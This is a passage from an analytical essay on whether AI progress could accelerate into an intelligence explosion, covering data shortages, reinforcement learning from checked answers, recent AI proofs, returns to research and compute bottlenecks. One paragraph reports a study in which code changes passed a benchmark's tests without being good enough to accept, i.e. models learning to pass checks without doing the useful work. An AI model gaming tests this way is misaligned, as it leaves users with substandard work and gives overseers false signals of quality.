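Developers could keep adding parameters without adding training text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equal to another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is almost three more years of progress. The resulting models would be expensive to run, but progress would slow gradually after new text ran out.

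Private messages and closed social networks might add enough text to delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the supply. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

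AI systems can produce text much more cheaply than people can. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. But training on this synthetic text can make a model worse. Models tend to repeat common patterns and leave out rare ones, so when each generation learns only from the previous one's output, the writing becomes more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably verify the quality of synthetic text on open-ended subjects. In mathematics, programming and games, developers can discard wrong answers, and synthetic data has worked much better there.

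### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning makes use of that difference. Instead of copying human solutions, the model learns from its own attempts:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to pass a set of tests.
2. The model makes many attempts at each problem.
3. The program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Training changes the parameters so that the choices in successful attempts become more likely.
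5. The improved model tries again, and moves on to harder problems as it succeeds more often.

The method needs problems and a way to check answers, but no human has to know the solutions. This matters for superintelligence because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system more capable than they are. However, the model must succeed occasionally, because otherwise it has no successful attempts to imitate.

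The checker also has to be very accurate when problems are hard. Suppose a model gets about ten out of 1,000 attempts right. A checker that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the failures will also accept about ten wrong answers, so about half of the accepted answers will teach the model something false. If the model succeeded half the time, the same checker would accept only about five wrong answers along with 500 right ones.

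### Mathematics in 2026

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematics an unusually good checker. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes reinforcement learning as ideally suited to mathematics, since AI systems can write proofs in Lean and learn from the result.

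In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A line of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much, so that the number of pairs would grow as *n* to a power that approaches 1. The model found arrangements in which the power stays a fixed amount above 1 however large *n* becomes. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that the power can be at least 1.014. The construction uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, and specialists had not expected that field to matter for this problem. OpenAI (2026) reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof.

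Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who commented on the proof for OpenAI, thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said the experts who assembled to study the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She may be right, but nobody had found one in nearly 80 years. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester gave a similar explanation of another AI proof, which solved a 50-year-old problem. He told The Decoder that a person would probably have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and given up, while the AI kept trying small variations. This kind of persistence is effective when each variation is easy to check.

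Later results were harder to explain as oversights. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. Mathematicians already had methods whose running time grows at a manageable rate, but the number of arithmetic steps depended on the number of digits in the data as well as the size of the problem. They had long wanted a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose step count depends only on the number of variables and limits. An OpenAI model found one, and the company released it on 24 November 2026. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

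The same release settled the other one, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The textbook version of the simplex method, a standard way of solving such problems, moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges always exists between any two corners, and OpenAI's model proved it false. Huiberts accepted the result without reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Gil Kalai had led open online collaborations on this conjecture in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, in 2015. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that neither collaboration succeeded and that the November release resolved both conjectures.

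Software can check a proof much faster than people can read it, as shown by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran it through several independently written checkers in case one had a bug. One checker took just under 28 minutes and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too many for any group of human referees to check in a day.

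Finding a proof can also be cheap. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results it published in the summer, though it didn't say how many attempts failed. Failures matter little in mathematics because a checker can discard them. Other results took far more effort. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. If all the agents ran throughout, that was about a century of machine time. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards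 the full problem, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

These results can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models and more computing time. They do rule out the idea that AI systems can only reproduce what is already in human text, and they make it hard to argue that a shortage of text will stop progress in fields with a reliable way to check answers.

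### Work without a quick checker

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback may be slow, noisy and expensive. If an experiment takes six weeks, a model that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment can learn from fewer than nine rounds a year, however fast it runs. Running many experiments in parallel gives more data per round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

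Feedback on management decisions is also slow, and luck affects the outcome. A proof can be verified with one check, but comparing two ways of running projects can take many trials. If the better way raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a company would need to try each on about 1,600 projects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

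Long projects also give little feedback for the work involved. Chan and colleagues use a rate of 500,000 tokens for eight hours of human work. At that rate, a six-month project of 1,000 working hours would take about 60 million tokens and produce one final result. If the project failed, that result wouldn't show which of thousands of decisions caused the failure. The same number of tokens would cover 1,000 one-hour tasks, each with its own result.

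A large company could generate the tokens without serious difficulty. OpenAI's estimated inference compute of 10¹³ tokens a day would be enough for about 160,000 such projects. Judging the projects is the difficult part. If the project is a piece of software with a thorough set of tests, a program can do most of the judging. If it is a business strategy, someone has to carry it out and wait for the results. Developers can ask another AI system to grade the work instead, but its mistakes have the same effect as those of the faulty checker, and they do the most damage on the hardest tasks.

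The forecast of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how well suited AI research is to current AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that it is even better suited than mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open new fields, and that mathematics is more than proof. Patel replied that AI companies care less about theory than about whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which experiments can measure. Trying thousands of small ideas would be worth far more to an AI company than settling thousands of minor conjectures is to mathematics.

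The argument is convincing for well-defined improvements, such as making a training program run faster. Researchers can test their ideas, but the tests often use scarce chips. The argument is weaker for changes whose value appears only in a full-sized model, because a company can't afford to run a thousand tests at that size.

### The missing records of long projects

In 2025, some critics of the *AI 2027* scenario argued that the need for training data on long tasks would delay the advances it forecast by several years, or even decades. The scenario required an AI that could carry out coding projects lasting about six months. It would have to keep track of perhaps a million tokens of code, test results and instructions, while most training passages are a few thousand tokens long. The critics thought a model would need to learn from complete records of long projects, including the drafts,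 mistakes and changes of plan. People publish finished papers and programs, but almost never the full record of how they made them. The critics argued that synthetic records wouldn't help, because a model that can't yet manage a long project can't produce a good example of one. Companies would have to pay many people to record their work, and each record would take months to make.

Progress since then counts against the strongest version of this argument. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Growth in this time horizon sped up as tasks got longer, when it should have slowed if the shortage of long records had already been a tight limit.

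The critics were probably wrong to assume that a model must master a task before it can supply useful examples. If a program can recognise success at the task, the model only has to succeed sometimes. Each successful attempt at a day-long task provides a complete record of a day's work, and a model that learns from many of these records may start to succeed at two-day tasks. Companies may also have bought or recorded long projects privately, in which case the critics were right that such records were needed but wrong about how long it would take to get them.

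The argument could still hold for projects lasting months. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and reaching 1,000 hours would take about six more doublings. Those would take a year and a half at the recent pace of three months each, or three and a half years at the earlier pace of seven. METR's tidy tasks are also little guide to long projects whose success is hard to judge. On such projects, a model can't easily collect its own good examples, so human records would remain valuable.

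### Whether the skill carries over

A model might not need feedback on every kind of work if skills from mathematics and programming carry over to other fields. OpenAI argues that they will, because the ability to keep a long argument consistent and connect distant ideas should also help in biology, engineering and medicine. The company also points out that the model behind the unit distance result was a general-purpose one with no special training for mathematics. This shows that a general-purpose system can do outstanding mathematics, but not that practice in mathematics made it better at anything else.

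Chan and colleagues say the key question about data is how broadly the method applies, and they leave it open. They cite some encouraging evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Such predictions require judgement, but developers could train this skill directly because past experiments supply the correct answers. They also cite a less encouraging study from March 2026, which found that many code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not be good enough for a project to accept. Even in programming, then, a model can learn to pass the tests without learning everything that makes the work useful.

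A clear test would be to give one of two copies of a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then compare them on work such as planning a laboratory's research or running a small business. If the extra training helped a great deal, the lack of feedback on such work would matter much less. If it didn't, AI could surpass humans in mathematics and programming years before it reached superintelligence.

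Even weak transfer might not delay progress for long if AI research itself goes well. People learn to run projects from a few dozen examples, so learning from sparse and noisy feedback must be possible. Automated researchers could look for methods that do the same and test some of them on problems with easily checked answers.

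## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers

An enormous automated workforce could still make slow progress if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Other fields have followed this pattern for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort had risen substantially across industries, products and firms, while results per researcher had fallen sharply. In one of their examples, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) describes a similar pattern in the whole US economy, where the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has only fluctuated.

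The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 22 times in 45 years. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. If the chips had done the research themselves, and twice the density had meant twice the researchers, progress would have accelerated even as ideas got harder to find. This comparison slightly overstates the researchers' contribution because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment. Still, diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, which depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

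### The condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, published the standard model of this race in 1995. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), its central equation is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it improves, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

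$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls each time efficiency doubles. Human researchers have kept progress going by recruiting more people.

Full automation supplies the recruits in another way. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation, with *c* as a new constant, gives:

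$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens at each doubling of efficiency if λ is 1.

| *r* | Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Researchers available | Time taken |
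|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 2 times as many | 2 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 times as many | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 2 times as many | 0.7 times as long |

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. This holds if better algorithms only make AI cheaper to run, but may not hold if they make AI more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", since the model adds workers without making any of them cleverer. The model also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, lead author on OpenAI's first GPT papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible and treats the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the cost of doing them. If a few brilliant researchers are worth more than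 any number of mediocre ones, smarter AI could speed up research more than the standard model predicts.

### Estimates for AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Nobody has a good count of the research effort in these areas, so they used the number of published papers instead. They measured the results of that effort using earlier estimates of how fast efficiency had improved. Their central values for *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent range for language models was 1.07 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The ranges for the other two areas were 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, so progress there could either accelerate or fade.

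The ranges are wide partly because only an average rate of improvement was available for each area, not a year-by-year record to compare with the paper counts. Counting papers by area also misses ideas borrowed from other areas, such as the residual connections used in language models, which were inspired by work in computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts *r* just below 1. This measure has the opposite fault to the paper counts, since it leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. If that outside effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's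 own, the true *r* is higher.

They also calculated that if the number of AI researchers grew while experiment compute stayed fixed, *r* would fall to about a third of these values, well below 1. That calculation assumes labour can replace experiments moderately well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers about this from two versions of their model.

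Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate under the more favourable estimates if there were no other bottleneck. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as at today's pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about nine doublings, or roughly a year and a half.

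This result depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio of the two exponents was more reliable than either one alone, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.6 and *r* stays the same, each doubling of efficiency takes 89 per cent as long as the one before. The tenfold speed-up then takes about three years and requires efficiency to rise about a million-fold, compared with about 370-fold in the original calculation. Progress still accelerates, but it could reach a limit before it becomes ten times faster.

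### How large the explosion could be

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated how far the feedback would go. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's chips fixed from then on.

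They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the company would make more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. They credited half of recent progress to growing compute, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

Their central estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached it by starting from an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times:

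| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes each AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Later training stages and better tools add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware, where new methods start to work | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as the easier discoveries run out | 1.2 |

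Each step is reasonable, but some of the sizes are little more than guesses. The first adjustment doubles *r*, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the remaining steps give an *r* of 0.6, and progress fades. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence, and noted that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five AI company employees. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

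The feedback loop also contributes less to the simulated speed-up than the headline figures suggest. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software progress would jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace as soon as the automated researchers started work, with a central value of 8. A constant eightfold pace would produce four years of overall progress in one year. With their central values, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, compared with 24 per cent in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the sudden arrival of a huge workforce. If automation arrives gradually, earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries, and the jump will be smaller.

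Progress must eventually slow as software approaches the limit of what it can do with a given amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden placed that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first fully automated researchers. They assumed that training such an AI would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human brain's lifetime learning is equivalent to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency about 10,000-fold. They expected further gains from better teaching material, more practice than a human lifetime allows, and learning methods that biology cannot use.

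Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or just under three orders of magnitude. Most of Davidson and Houlden's range therefore lies far beyond any improvement researchers have measured. On their central values, progress accelerates for only a few orders of magnitude before it starts to slow.

An intelligence explosion might also stop well short of the theoretical limit. Ord points out that silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have limits, and that the AI starting the process may have flaws it can't overcome. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

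When *r* is above 1 and progress has no ceiling, the Jones model predicts infinite growth in a finite time, which is impossible. If Chan and colleagues' series continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 19 months. They recognise that real constraints prevent this. Ord argues that infinite growth requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, and he expects every kind of improvement to have some minimum time. He thinks growth would therefore speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. A steady rate could still be dangerous, since a tenfold faster pace would fit a decade of software progress into a year.

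### How fast algorithms are improving

Every estimate of *r* for AI depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency has grown, and researchers disagree widely about that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says roughly twofold to sixfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3.5-fold from the growth of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of sixfold, which rises to ninefold for the models with the best algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho guessed about tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over two years, efficiency would grow ninefold at an annual rate of threefold and a hundredfold at an annual rate of tenfold.

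Researchers have little data. AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks often become too easy before researchers can measure a long trend. Some estimates cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while Ho's guess also includes the reinforcement learning and other training that follow. Statistical methods can also change an estimate greatly. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill argued that this could have made its estimate of progress as much as nine times too high.

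A higher estimate of efficiency growth makes an explosion look more likely. When progress is steady, *r* equals the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Replacing threefold efficiency growth with tenfold slightly more than doubles *r*, which would bring all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates above 2.

But some of this progress may depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both help more in larger models. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient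 as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold.

On this account, much of the apparent steady progress from new ideas came from a few old ideas that helped more as companies bought more chips. An *r* estimated during rapid chip growth would then be too high for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the benefit of those old ideas would stop growing.

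But the evidence has a serious weakness. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for different methods.

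Given all this, Ho considered a software-only explosion less likely than he had before, though still possible. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to assume how many researchers a smarter AI is worth. They ask how much more productive research becomes as AI improves, which companies could measure. Their model describes each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates without any growth in other inputs if the product of the three is greater than 1:

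$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in capability} \times \text{gain in research effort} > 1$$

The first term is *r*, which they set to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year. For the second term, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Progress therefore accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

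They estimate that the actual gain has been no more than about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

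Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result would fall to about 4 per cent. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because research also needs compute. But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise. They believe the gain per point has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

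The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent figure. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the first term is about 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, so the loop would already be strong enough on the same productivity figures. If half of that tenfold growth, measured in doublings, came from bigger training runs, the threshold would return to almost 15 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise it further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, an increase the calculation leaves out.

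The finding that AI is still below the threshold depends on choosing a growth rate near the bottom of the published range. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by reporting how much compute they use for training and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Passing the threshold once doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because links in the feedback loop can weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even reducing that process's compute to zero would only double the efficiency of the whole run. Some improvements also have low limits. If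 a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

One test suggests that AI agents may run out of improvements sooner than human researchers do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. This was a single run on one task, and a newer model might find improvements that the agent missed. But if the pattern is general, running millions of copies of the same AI would add much less than the Jones model predicts, and progress would depend on how much each new generation of AI could find.

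Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broader abilities that most paid work requires. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency includes this ability but not the broader ones. An ECI score or a count of algorithmic improvements might therefore rise very quickly without AI coming close to superintelligence.

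Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow acceleration could broaden if a system used to improve benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help with the work that AI now does worst.

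## Whether research can speed up without more computing power for experiments

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Nobody can tell from a neural network's design alone how well it will learn. To test a change, a researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the change helps. A company also has to check that several changes work together before it commits months of computing to a final model. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, a much larger automated workforce would have to share about as many experiments as people run today.

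This exploratory work already costs far more than the final models do. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure spread the cost over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion, for a total of about $5 billion. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million.

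Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. They put the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released, and outsiders don't know the split. Experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them.

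### A formula for two inputs

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y* is research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour (the thinking work that people or AI systems do), α is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. *Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 today. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to the Cobb-Douglas form, in which *Y* is *K* to the power α times *L* to the power 1 − α.

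If compute and labour have equal weights and experiment compute stays fixed, a 100-fold increase in labour raises research effort only about twofold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and 30-fold when σ is 2. The table gives results for larger workforces.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
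| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

A σ of 0.5 describes a job in which half the time goes to thinking and half to experiments, one after the other. Even if the thinking takes no time, the experiments take as long as before, so the job finishes at most twice as fast.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what σ implies for an intelligence explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the returns to research effort (*r*) to exceed 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1) with equal weights, *r* must exceed 2, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are all below that. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since an unchanging team of humans would then speed up too. Even without indefinite acceleration, research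 at σ = 0.83 could run about 30 times as fast as today before the shortage of experiments stopped it from speeding up further.

### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants research done cheaply will shift towards whichever input has become cheaper, and it will shift further if that input is a good replacement for the other. With *w* for wages and *p* for the price of compute, the relationship is:

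$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is about 2.

They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They calculated training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for the models each company released in a year. Some wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts, and the rest came from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They had no figures for experiment compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

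The baseline model uses the raw amount of experiment compute and gives σ = 2.58, which means labour replaces compute well. The alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it uses the number of such experiments a company could run, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra large experiments.

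The same figures can support both answers. At a hypothetical company, wages and headcount stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the company uses 300 times as much of it, both for experiments and for final models. If the relevant input is raw compute, σ is about 2.5, because a tenfold fall in price led to a 300-fold rise in use. If the relevant input is large experiments, σ is zero, because each one is now 300 times bigger and costs 30 times more, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before.

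The invented company runs the same number of large experiments because its experiment compute is a fixed share of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed share in their data too, and they warn that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI suggest that compute outside the final runs is about nine times the compute in them, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one-third. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio has stayed constant, but if it has changed over time, both estimates could change.

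They repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Change to the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The gap between the two columns remains after every change, but the baseline is less certain than it looks. When compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls to 0.89, which would limit the speedup in research to roughly 300 times. That estimate's margin of error includes 1, so it is also consistent with no limit.

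The baseline uses the better data. But if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed σ, yet it changed σ enormously. This suggests that size matters somehow, but does not show that only the largest experiments count. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Factories as a guide to AI research

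Before Whitfill and Wu's study, sceptics had to use estimates of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that this value would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Replying in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculated that a σ of about 0.7 would limit AI research to six times its present speed. Estimates from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

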